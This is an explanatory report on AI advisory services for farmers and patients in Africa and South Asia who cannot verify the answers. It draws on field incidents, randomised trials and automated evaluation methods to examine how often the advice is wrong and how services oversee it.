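# Overseeing AI advice given to users who cannot check the answers

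## Who gets AI advice they cannot check?

Farmers, pregnant women and health workers in Africa and South Asia can now ask AI assistants for advice. These assistants answer questions by text or voice, and are usually built on a large language model (a program that writes text after training on very large amounts of it). Charities, companies and governments run the services, often in local languages and sometimes over an ordinary phone call. The services are meant for people who have had little access to expert advice, so many users have no good way to check whether an answer is right. Overseeing the advice means arranging for someone or something else to check it for them.

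*An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) describes a typical exchange. A farmer in Kenya has fall armyworm, a pest whose larvae destroy maize, in her field. She asks an app about it aloud in Kikuyu and photographs the leaves. The app identifies the pest and recommends a chemical spray. In Pethe's version she cannot afford the spray. Suppose instead that she can, and that the app also gives a dose in millilitres per tank of water. She then has to decide whether to mix that amount.

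Checking means finding out whether an answer is right before acting on it, by knowledge, reading, search or asking someone. A farmer who reads well and has a data connection could do it in several ways:

- Read the label on the bottle, which gives the dose. A farmer who cannot read gets nothing from it, and one who reads only Kikuyu gets little from a label in English.
- Search for the chemical online. This takes a smartphone, data and a language in which people write about farming. *KrishokBondhu* (2025), a paper on a telephone advisory system for Bengali speakers, points out that much farming knowledge is in English or in technical Bengali that farmers may not follow.
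- Compare two sources. A caller on a basic phone has one source, and it is gone when the call ends.
- Notice that the number looks wrong. This needs no reading and no internet, only experience. A farmer who has used the product for years will balk at ten times the usual amount, and a farmer who has never used it will not.

People may be unable to check AI advice for three reasons. Some cannot read the answer or anything else on the subject. Some can read it but lack the expertise to judge it. And some have nobody within reach who could judge it for them. One person may have all three problems, but a remedy for one does little to solve the others. For example, spoken output brings advice to people who cannot read, but it does not help them judge that advice.

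In some of the places these services cover, many people cannot read. Around 30% of people in Malawi do not read or write, according to *AI Chatbot Delivers Multilingual Support to African Farmers*, an article by the chip maker NVIDIA about UlangiziAI, a farming assistant from the charity Opportunity International. Each UlangiziAI answer includes citations and links to its source. MahaVISTAAR, a state-backed assistant in the Indian state of Maharashtra, also shows where its information comes from, so that farmers "know they can trust it", in the words of the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). Links do not help voice-only users, who speak to the assistant and hear its answers but cannot or do not read them.

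People who cannot read can still look for information and compare sources. Before launching a pregnancy chatbot, the Indian maternal-health organisation ARMMAN studied how pregnant women and new mothers look for information. Anand's *Building Agency Among Women Through a Pregnancy Care Chatbot* describes a 28-year-old woman who had never attended school and had lost two pregnancies. She sent her question as a voice note and played the audio reply at once. Other women in the study searched YouTube by voice, scanned the pictures in the results and compared several sources before deciding what to trust. Whether women did this depended little on literacy and more on curiosity, which earlier complications often increased. Comparing videos gives them some check on the advice, but a weak one, because several videos can repeat the same mistake.

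It is harder to see when users cannot judge the advice, because they can still use the service and like it. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which the research firm 60 Decibels questioned over 800 farmers who had used five new farm assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The farmers were more willing to recommend these assistants than other digital farm services. Yet 33% did not find the information easy to understand, and farmers with less schooling reported this more often. The true share among small farmers is probably higher, since 30% of the sample had a university, polytechnic or other higher degree. High satisfaction is also poor evidence of accuracy, because a farmer who cannot tell a right dose from a wrong one can be pleased with either.

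### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

Collis and colleagues follow one question through such a system. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, calls the service and asks in Swahili when to plant. The system goes through five steps before it replies.

1. Speech recognition turns the recording into written Swahili.
2. Machine translation turns the Swahili into English, the language in which most of these systems do their main work.
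3. The system classifies the question as one about beans that also needs a weather forecast, and requests the forecast from an outside provider. It then looks up planting advice and calendars for Kenyan beans in a store of farming documents.
4. The language model writes an answer from the forecast and the passages it has found.
5. Machine translation turns the answer into Swahili, and a speech program reads it aloud.

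The farmer hears the reply five to eight seconds after asking. She does not see the Swahili transcript, the English translation or the passages. If the first step changed "beans" to another crop, she could notice only if the final answer seemed odd. Answers over the phone must also be short, which leaves less room for a warning or a reason that might help her judge them.

Most of the services in the Kenya and Bihar programme rely on retrieval, which means looking up passages in a chosen set of documents and having the model answer from them. *KrishokBondhu* gives the usual argument for it: a general-purpose model without such documents often gives vague or incorrect advice, because it may ignore local crop varieties, pest cycles and soils. UlangiziAI also uses retrieval, answering from a 450-page production manual by Malawi's Ministry of Agriculture. Retrieval gives the people who run a service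 more control over what it tells farmers, and it moves some of the checking to whoever wrote and selected the documents. This is only a partial safeguard, because even if experts approved every page of the manual, they have not approved the model's answer, which may draw on the wrong page or say something the page does not support.

### The services and their reach

Most figures on reach come from the organisations that run or fund the services. The latest count for FarmerChat, an app that Devex's *AI for agriculture* describes as designed for low-literacy users, is in *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale*, by Digital Green, the nonprofit behind the app. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* covers its review process. Kisan e-Mitra is narrower. India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare told parliament in *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives*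 (2026) that it answers questions about PM-KISAN, a government scheme that pays farmers directly, and not about pests. In February 2026 the government launched a second service, Bharat-VISTAAR, for crop advice, and its numbers are in the Press Information Bureau's *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026). Figures for Darli, which belongs to the company Farmerline, come through *Agronomic advisory enhanced by AI*, published by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* gives a plot count for Virtual Agronomist, built by the organisation iSDA.

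| Service and place | Channel | Reported reach | Whose figure | Who reviews answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat: India, Kenya, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Brazil, Zimbabwe | App, by voice, photo or text | Over 1.6 million farmers and 8 million answers (June 2026) | Digital Green | Local agronomists and vets validate responses regularly |
| Kisan e-Mitra: India | PM-KISAN app and web, by voice | Over 9.5 million queries (February 2026) | India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare | None named |
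| Bharat-VISTAAR: India | Phone call, app or web | Over 300,000 farmers and 7.2 million queries (July 2026) | Press Information Bureau | None named |
| UlangiziAI: Malawi | WhatsApp, with help from local agents | Over 4,000 questions in a three-month pilot | Opportunity International, through NVIDIA | None named |
| Darli: Ghana and, by its maker's count, 59 other countries | Toll-free call, WhatsApp or web | Over 1 million users and 8.5 million interactions | Farmerline, through GSMA | Agronomists test the model; helpline staff take up flagged calls |
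| Virtual Agronomist: seven African countries | WhatsApp | Over 350,000 plots | World Bank | None named |
| ARMMAN's pregnancy chatbot: India | WhatsApp, by voice note or text | Pilot in Mumbai | Anand | None named |

PROMPTS, another health service, answers text messages from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, with support from human helpdesk staff. ASHABot answers questions from India's community health workers over WhatsApp and passes those it cannot answer to human experts.

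The numbers in the table measure different things. Query counts can far exceed the number of users. *AI grievance redressal for PM-Kisan beneficiaries nationwide*, from Kisan e-Mitra's developer, Wadhwani AI, reports over 3 million resolved grievances from about 290,000 farmers, or roughly ten each. Headlines can be even less accurate as counts of users. *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026), from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, credits the service with 140 million "connected" farmers, several hundred times the number the government reports as served. No operator publishes how many of its users cannot check what they hear, which is the most important number for oversight.

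The people least able to check AI advice may be under-represented among its users so far. Of the services in the table, only Darli and Bharat-VISTAAR can be called from a basic phone, and Bharat-VISTAAR began with only Hindi and English. The others require a smartphone or help from someone who has one. In Malawi, Opportunity International hires and trains local people and gives them smartphones so that they can help farmers use UlangiziAI. FarmerChat's million users in India include frontline workers as well as farmers. (A frontline worker is a community health worker, clinical officer or farm adviser who deals directly with the people they advise.) As services expand to ordinary phone lines and less widely spoken languages, the share of users who cannot check the advice should rise.

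Few services have people review their AI's advice, and the reviews that do exist would seldom catch a wrong dose before a farmer sprays it. FarmerChat's agronomists and vets validate responses that farmers receive and feed corrections back into the models, which improves later answers. Darli has a tool that analyses conversations for negative feeling, or for topics that need more help, and refers those to helpline staff. A farmer who trusts a wrong dose would show no negative feeling, so the tool might not flag the conversation. Both arrangements are oversight substitutes, meaning they do some of the checking the user cannot do, but neither ensures that a person has looked at a given answer before the farmer acts on it.

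### What the user would have instead

An assistant that is sometimes wrong may still be better than the advice it replaces, so any judgement of it depends on what that advice is. Most small farmers would not be giving up visits from an agronomist. Pethe gives ratios of about one public adviser to 1,150 farmers in India and one to 5,000 in Kenya. Collis and colleagues give somewhat better ratios from older sources, including one to 1,000 for Kenya from a 2012 government document. Even the better ratios allow few visits. An Indian adviser who saw five farmers every working day would see each of the 1,150 about once a year, and a Kenyan adviser with 5,000 farmers would take over four years to see them all, which is too long to wait for help with an armyworm outbreak.

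Advisers also divide their time unevenly. According to figures Pethe cites, government advisers in India reach only 10% of farm households, and large farmers are 22 times as likely to see one as farmers with less than a hectare. Women and people in remote areas also get less of advisers' time. In Malawi, according to NVIDIA, farmers regularly walk ten miles or more to a government office and find it closed.

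Farmers can also consult human experts by phone, on a small scale. India's Kisan Sarathi service routes their questions to a network of 4,767 government scientists. IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026) reports 29.5 million registered farmers but only 1.92 million queries since July 2021. The AI service Bharat-VISTAAR received almost four times as many queries in under six months. Many of those may have been quick requests for a price or a forecast, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people ask a machine far more than they asked the scientists. Rural Voice's report on FarmerChat, which follows a Digital Green announcement, puts in-person advice at up to 3,300 rupees per farmer a year and the app at 33. Having an expert check every answer would cancel much of that saving.

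Where there are no public advisers, input dealers fill part of the gap. They sell seed, fertiliser and pesticide, and their income depends on what they recommend. A dealer may know the products well and may be the only person nearby who can read the label aloud, but will tend to recommend what is in stock. A farmer who asks a dealer for a second opinion on an assistant's recommendation is asking someone who gains if she buys. Assistants can have the same conflict. In Ghana, Darli's pest tool recommends a treatment and then suggests nearby dealers who sell it, and agribusinesses use Farmerline's call centre to sell inputs to farmers. These links are a reason to ask who pays for the service, though they do not prove that the advice is slanted.

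According to Pethe's figures, about 42% of Indian farm households got technical advice from any source during the main season in 2019. For the rest, the alternative to the assistant was presumably habit, guesswork or a neighbour's example. This strengthens the case for assistants only somewhat, because wrong advice can do more harm than no advice. A farmer with no advice may leave the armyworm alone and lose part of the crop, while a farmer given a precise but wrong dose may lose the crop and the money spent on the chemical, and also breathe in the spray.

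Patients more often reach a professional, but only briefly. Anand cites a multi-country study in which consultations with doctors in India averaged 3.8 minutes, which leaves little time to ask whether a chatbot's answer was right. One woman told ARMMAN's researchers that she would take her questions to the chatbot because there "no one would insult me at least" and she could ask as often as she liked. Her other sources were relatives and social media, which ARMMAN considers a frequent source of wrong advice.

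## What happens when people act on AI advice they cannot judge?

Poor literacy, lack of expertise and having nobody to ask often occur together, so it is hard to separate their effects. Judging by what has been reported, lack of expertise is easiest to study in people who can read. A farmer in China lost a crop to a chatbot's herbicide plan. Business owners in Kenya got AI advice in a randomised trial, in which people are randomly chosen to get a service or not so that researchers can attribute later differences to it. In another randomised trial, British adults asked chatbots what to do about an illness.

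### A herbicide plan for sesame

Wu, a 67-year-old farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, China, killed his sesame by following advice from an AI app he had used for more than a year. The fullest source is *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a Lizhi News report reprinted on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). The journalist interviewed Wu and read his chat log. Wu asked the app about everything, including when to spray and fertilise. At first he only half believed the answers, but they seemed thorough, and in time he followed them completely.

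Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that Wu asked the app about his sesame on 10 July 2026 and said he wanted to spray by drone. The app produced a full weed and pest plan for 100 mu (about 6.7 hectares), listing two insecticides and two herbicides. One herbicide, haloxyfop-P-methyl, kills only grasses, but the other, fomesafen, kills broadleaf weeds, and sesame is a broadleaf plant. Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the whole field. By the next day the weeds and the sesame were dying, the sesame faster. He lost 150 mu (10 hectares), and the newspaper reports an estimated loss of around 150,000 yuan.

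The English coverage can mislead. TechRadar's *Farmer ends up killing 25 acres of his crops after trusting AI* (2026) calls the herbicides "flupyrimethalin" and "flusulfasulfaether", which look like mistranslations and will not help a reader identify either product. The Chinese report gives the chemical names clearly. The OECD incident record *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) gives the area as 150 acres, six times the actual 150 mu.

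To spot the mistake, Wu would have needed to know how fomesafen acts on sesame. Haloxyfop suits a broadleaf crop, and fomesafen kills the kind of weed that haloxyfop leaves alive. Even knowing that sesame is a broadleaf plant would not have been enough, because farmers routinely use fomesafen on soybean, which is also a broadleaf plant.

Few broadleaf herbicides are safe on sesame. In a Chinese screening study, *芝麻田苗后阔叶杂草除草剂筛选及安全性评价*, researchers tested 17 on potted sesame and judged only two, isoproturon and bentazone, to be reasonably safe. In the field, isoproturon spotted the leaves and slowed growth at first, though the plants recovered within 30 days. Bentazone controlled less than 40% of the weeds. 刘, 赵 and colleagues (2024), in *我国芝麻田杂草防控现状及建议*, surveyed China's main sesame areas and reported a serious shortage of usable herbicides. A correct answer to Wu's question would therefore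 have been disappointing, because it could have offered only a few products and would have had to warn of some crop damage or poor weed control. Someone who cannot judge either answer will probably prefer the complete plan.

The information Wu lacked was available nearby. A pesticide shop near him told the journalist that fomesafen is for soybean fields and must not be used on sesame. An agricultural technician said some other crops can tolerate it, but only if the farmer aims it at the weeds instead of spraying the whole field. The app also correctly named fomesafen when Wu asked why his crop had died. But his question revealed that the crop was dead, so the answer does not prove that the app would have warned him beforehand. Asking whether each product was safe on sesame might have exposed the problem, but Wu had no reason to ask.

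His year of good answers was weaker evidence of the app's reliability than it must have seemed. Suppose, for illustration, that one answer in a hundred is seriously wrong and that a farmer asks two questions a week. After a year, or about a hundred answers, he has a better than one in three chance of never having received a seriously wrong one. He would also notice only errors with obvious effects. If he follows the app's advice and fertilises a week late, he may lose a little yield and never connect the two. Good answers about fertiliser are also weak evidence that the app can correctly identify which herbicides kill sesame.

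The chat had a warning in small print at the top that AI output might contain errors and that users should verify it. Wu had never noticed it, though nothing in the report suggests that he was unable to read it. He told the journalist that one sentence of caution with the plan itself would have prevented the loss. TechRadar argues that an ordinary web search or a call to a technician would have saved the crop, which is probably true. But a general warning applies equally to the good answers and the bad one, so Wu could not have used it to tell which answer to check.

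The company's customer service replied that the app has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. Staff said they would look for the source of the mistake and record the farmer's loss. The small print may or may not protect the company legally. The evidence is one farmer's account and his chat log with an unnamed app, so it does not show how often such losses happen.

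### The same suggestions, different choices

We also cannot tell from Wu's loss whether farmers like him do better or worse overall with an assistant. A field experiment in Kenya offers a comparison for business advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues used Facebook adverts to recruit 640 owners of small businesses such as food stalls, clothes shops, poultry farms and internet cafés. They gave about half of the owners, chosen at random, a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The assistant answered each business question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to get more detail on one of them.

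The other half got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization as a placebo, so that both groups received some kind of help. The researchers expected few people to use the guides, and only one owner later mentioned them. Over the next two months the researchers surveyed everyone four times about weekly and monthly revenue and profit, and combined the answers into one index of performance. About 97% of the owners completed all four surveys.

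The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. The researchers had also planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had started out above and below the median. Weak performers did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while strong performers may have done over 15% better. (The 2024 working paper put the loss at about 8%.)

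The online appendix by Otis and colleagues gives a p-value for each result, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The last column adjusts for testing several groups, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

| Comparison | Published result | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
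| All owners | No detectable effect | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weak performers | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Strong performers | Possibly over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gap between weak and strong | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The evidence is stronger for the weak performers' loss than for the strong performers' gain, which could be chance. The size of both effects is uncertain. In a February 2024 version of their paper, Otis and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. In rough percentages, these run from a 3% loss to a 16% loss for weak performers, and from a slight loss to a 30% gain for strong ones. The owners also reported their revenue and profits themselves.

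#### Why advice might have hurt the weaker businesses

Weak and strong performers differed in which of the AI's suggestions they acted on. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that everyone received generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising, alongside more specific ones. The researchers found little sign that weak performers asked worse questions or got worse answers. Weak performers sent a median of nine messages and strong performers eight. When the researchers had GPT-4 sort the business questions and answers by topic, the two groups looked much alike.

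The main evidence comes from the surveys, in which owners described in their own words what they had changed. About 41% of weak performers without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. The assistant made no clear difference to this share among strong performers, but those who had it used more unusual and specific words, and some described changes that fitted their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts. Another added gaming accessories to an internet café, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*.

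Two chats in the appendix show how this might happen. A milk seller, one of the weak performers, had raised prices after the supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant offered five ideas, starting with explaining the increase to customers. The seller typed 5, for flexible pricing, and got suggestions that included a free litre with every ten, loyalty points and buy-one-get-one-free days. Most of these would cut the seller's profits when costs had just gone up. It is unclear from the chat whether the seller tried them. The seller did try the assistant's idea of adding other dairy products, but could not find a reliable supplier, and customers did not like the products.

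One strong performer, who owned a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus, argued with the assistant. When it suggested unusual dishes, the owner replied that they would cost more to make and that higher prices might scare off customers on low and middle incomes. The owner later tried some new special meals, with fair results, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The assistant suggested asking customers for their opinions, but the owner pointed out that some were only passing through, so their views might be a poor guide. The owner could check each suggestion against knowledge of the customers that the assistant did not have.

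The two chats are illustrations that the researchers picked from about 280 owners who asked questions, and there are reasons to doubt the wider explanation:

- The researchers changed their minds about it. In February 2024 they wrote that weak performers did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks. Later versions replaced this with the choice of advice. Both explanations come from exploring the data afterwards, although the split between weak and strong performers was planned.
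- Seven sets of survey questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, on matters such as management practices and use of time, showed no consistent pattern.
- Discounts and advertising are not a mark of a failing business. Among strong performers without the assistant, about 55% mentioned them, slightly more than among weak performers who had it. They could still have been the wrong move for the weaker businesses.
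- The numbers do not fit easily. If the only change was that 12 more owners in every hundred turned to discounts or advertising, each would have had to lose about 80% of their business to pull the group's average down by nearly 10%. Owners who were discounting anyway may have discounted more, and short survey answers will miss a lot, but the count of mentions can explain only part of the loss.

The harm to weak performers is therefore a fairly solid result, and the choice of advice is a plausible but unproven reason for it. The researchers had also warned everyone with the assistant that its advice might be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to adopt. This warning was much more visible than Wu's small print, but it did not prevent the losses. Because everyone with the assistant received it, the experiment cannot show whether it helped.

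### How medical advice gets lost in conversation

In the Kenyan experiment, nobody could say for certain which suggestions were right. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, describes a University of Oxford trial that used medical cases with agreed answers, so the researchers could see where good advice was lost. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten cases. Three doctors wrote the cases and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

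Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the controls, used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service's. Each group provided 600 responses.

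When the researchers gave the full cases directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. Choosing the right action matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition, because someone who goes to hospital in time can leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Both groups tended to rate urgent cases as less urgent than they were, an error called undertriage.

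The researchers also checked each conversation for any mention of a relevant condition, which shows how much information was lost at each stage.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Named one while talking to a participant | Participant named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

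The model left out over a quarter of the correct suggestions, partly because participants did not tell it everything it needed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones case did not give the location, severity or frequency of the pain, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

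Small omissions could have large effects. Two participants worked from the same case, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a dangerous bleed around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That person got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. The participant may not have known that the sudden onset mattered, and nothing in the reply would have shown that a crucial fact was missing.

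Participants left out about half of the models' remaining correct suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Participants wrote down 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. They got a mixture of good and bad suggestions, and most could not tell them apart. This is close to the Kenyan explanation, but the evidence here is more direct because doctors had settled the right answers beforehand.

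Some participants found ways to check the advice. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Another, whose case was renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), noticed a misunderstanding and steered the model back to a correct answer. Others relied on how the answer sounded, including one who said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A developer could easily have missed these problems before launch. All three models did well on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which cases real people would find hard.

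The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the percentages don't measure how often the models of late 2026 fail. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical knowledge, but thought it unclear whether their users would do better. Even in 2024, the models' knowledge of the conditions was not the main problem. A newer model could recover much of the loss if it asked for missing facts as a doctor does, and more if it gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. It would take a trial with real users to find out whether people would then follow the recommendation.

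### What carries over to people who cannot read

All this evidence concerns people with more schooling or better access to information than many users of the farm and health services. Nine in ten of the Kenyan owners had at least started college. The British participants could reread their case, the questions and the whole conversation. They still struggled, which suggests that literacy alone is not enough to judge advice.

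People who cannot read will probably also leave out important facts sometimes, since including them depends on knowing what matters, not on reading. A mother who describes her baby's fever over the phone may not know to mention that he has stopped feeding. Wu's confidence grew because the answers he received kept seeming good, and the same can happen to a farmer who only hears the answers.

We can reasonably infer that voice-only users will do worse than the people in these studies. A caller who hears five suggestions cannot scroll back, so she has to remember them to compare them. She also will not see a written warning.

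Some of them might also do better. The experiment in Kenya divided people by business performance, not education, and the fast-food owner argued from experience of the stall's customers. A farmer who has never been to school but has grown sesame for thirty years may know which sprays kill it, and would then have caught the mistake that Wu missed. She is more at risk when the assistant recommends a crop or product that is new to her. Poor literacy is therefore a rough guide to who needs protection, and a service should also check whether the advice goes beyond what the user has done before.

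The comparison with the control group applies least well to users of these services. The controls were British adults who had no chatbot but could use search engines and the National Health Service's website, which many users of these services cannot. Even with those sources, most of the controls chose the wrong course of action. An assistant that did no better than those sources could still help someone who would otherwise rely on a relative's guess.

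## How often is the advice wrong, and can automated tests tell?

Nobody has published how often these services give farmers or patients wrong answers in actual use. Researchers have instead tested assistants, or the models behind them, on prepared questions. Their results range from about one serious dosage error in a hundred pesticide questions to half of all emergencies rated less urgent than they were. Much of this spread is because the researchers counted different things as errors.

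Most of the tests use a golden question set, a list of questions with answers approved by experts. Developers put the questions to an assistant and compare its answers with the approved ones. Experts can make the comparison by hand, but they are slow and expensive, so many teams use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge gets the question, the assistant's answer, written scoring instructions and usually the approved answer. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, so a team can repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the documents. If such a test reliably caught dangerous answers, it would be the cheapest available substitute for oversight.

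### How FarmerChat builds an answer

FarmerChat's developers have published more about its workings than most. Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, describe a store of research papers, crop guidelines, lists of banned chemicals and transcripts of farming videos. The system translates a question into English first, because answers written directly in the local language scored worse. It then goes through four steps:

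1. A model works out what the farmer wants.
2. It rewrites the question in light of the earlier conversation and splits it into smaller ones.
3. The system searches the store for passages, and GPT-4 filters and ranks them.
4. GPT-3.5 writes an answer from the best passages, which the system translates back and can read aloud.

In 2024 this version answered about 75% of questions. For two-thirds of the questions it didn't answer, the store held too little information. Giving a farmer no answer is usually safer than giving a guess.

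A model judge graded each answer by splitting it into statements and comparing them with the passages the system had retrieved. Nearly 80% of answers got a high score for "faithfulness" to those passages, meaning above 0.7, so an answer could pass with a quarter of its statements unsupported. The score also doesn't measure whether the passages are correct. If the search returned an outdated dose, an answer that repeated it exactly would get full marks. A separate score for relevance was high for 67% of answers.

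One lead farmer in Meru County told the researchers, "The answers are 100% correct." The judge's scores could not show whether this was true, because there were no expert-approved answers to compare the app's answers with. The models in this version are also long out of date, so the figures are more useful for understanding the method than for judging the app today.

### Checking answers fact by fact

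Digital Green later built a test with approved answers. For *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), experienced farm advisers in Bihar corrected a model's answers to real farmers' questions, producing 11,966 approved answers. Language models then split these into 110,723 "golden facts", about nine per answer, each containing one instruction with its details. One gives the first urea dose for rice as 60 kg per hectare, 21 days after transplanting.

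To test an assistant, a language model splits the new answer into facts in the same way and looks for a match for each golden fact. "Sixty kilograms per hectare, three weeks after transplanting" is a match. "Apply urea after transplanting" is not, because it leaves out the dose and the date. The matches give three scores:

- Recall is the share of the golden facts that appear in the assistant's answer.
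- Precision is the share of the assistant's facts that match a golden fact.
- F1 combines the two: twice their product, divided by their sum.

Suppose the approved answer contains nine facts and the assistant gives six, three of which match. Recall is 3/9 (33%), precision is 3/6 (50%), and F1 is 40%.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, after training on expert-corrected answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
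| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 64.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4o, after training on a larger mixed set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

Precision here is the share of a model's facts that match the expert's answer. A precision of 53% does not mean that 47% of the advice is false, because an unmatched fact may be true but missing from the expert's answer. Llama 3 8B reached 94.2% precision by giving very little information. The trained models were experimental. The FarmerChat app itself used retrieval, and the researchers did not compare the two approaches.

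The test for contradictions comes closer to what a farmer needs to know. On 200 pesticide questions, the trained models contradicted the golden facts at a rate of 1.4%, against 3.2% for the untrained ones, or roughly three contradictions against six. Doses more than twice the recommended amount appeared at most twice. The researchers' example of such an error is an answer that recommends 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water instead of 0.5 ml. These counts are too small to establish how common such errors are, since even two in 200 would be consistent with a true rate between about 0.1% and 3.6%.

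The scoring rules could also miss an error like the one that killed Wu's sesame. They do not count a different method for the same goal as a contradiction, which is sensible when one answer recommends picking off pests by hand and another recommends a trap. But if the approved answer named one herbicide for sesame and the assistant added fomesafen, the addition would probably count as an unmatched fact, just like a harmless tip about hoeing. It would count as a contradiction only if the expert had written that fomesafen must not be used on sesame. The rules also discard advice to consult an expert, so an assistant gets no credit for it in the fact scores.

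Automated tests can disagree about which model is better. The researchers also ran the kind of faithfulness test used on FarmerChat in 2024, and GPT-4o Mini's score fell slightly after training, from 0.81 to 0.76, although the model did much better on the golden facts. Four agronomists who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the trained one in 203 of 308 cases. A team that relied on the faithfulness score would have chosen the untrained one.

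### 114 questions and a model judge

Collis and colleagues compared a model judge directly with human experts. They worked on AIEP, the programme behind the five farm assistants in Kenya and Bihar. Agronomists in Kenya and India helped write 114 questions and answers in English, based partly on common questions among the 28,896 that users had asked. The team kept the set private so that developers could not train models on it.

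The questions went to several language models, not to the five finished assistants. Agronomists and a model judge then rated the answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, practical usefulness and clarity. The agronomists gave all the models high ratings, with no statistically significant differences between them. The judge's average ratings were similar, though sometimes a little lower.

The ratings of individual answers agreed much less, with only low to medium correlations. Two graders can give the same average and still disagree about which answers are bad. If an agronomist fails only the third of ten answers and the judge fails only the eighth, both report 90%, but the judge has passed an answer the agronomist would have stopped. The correlations may slightly understate how well the judge agrees with experts, since there is little variation to compare when almost every answer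 gets high marks. Collis and colleagues concluded that a judge can stand in for experts for a broad assessment, but that finer comparisons need better tests.

The agronomists also struggled to write nontrivial questions with only one right answer. How much fertiliser to apply depends on what the farmer grew on the plot before, how much she has already applied, and what she can find and afford. An approved answer is right for the plot the expert had in mind, so an assistant can match it and still be wrong for the farmer who is asking. Another assistant might sensibly ask what she grew last season and score badly because it has not yet given a dose.

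### Fever cases in Nigeria

Triage means sorting a message by urgency, and its errors are easier to count because each case has a label. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 artificial fever cases based on statistics from 1,200 patient visits to clinics in Oyo State, Nigeria. A model had to choose whether to refer the patient within the hour, refer them the same day or treat them at the clinic. Each case included measurements such as temperature, pulse and, when available, a malaria test result.

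Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right label in 67.5% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 59.5%, Llama 3.3 70B in 43.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 39.0%. Two other models scored about 1% or less because they wrote explanations without the required label. Half of the cases needed referral within the hour, so always choosing that label would have scored 50%, higher than Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B.

All six models got a perfect safety score, but the score counts an error only when a patient needs referral within the hour and the model sends them home for treatment. A model could delay referring a child with meningitis until later in the day and still count as safe. The two models with unreadable answers scored 100% because they never wrote "treat here".

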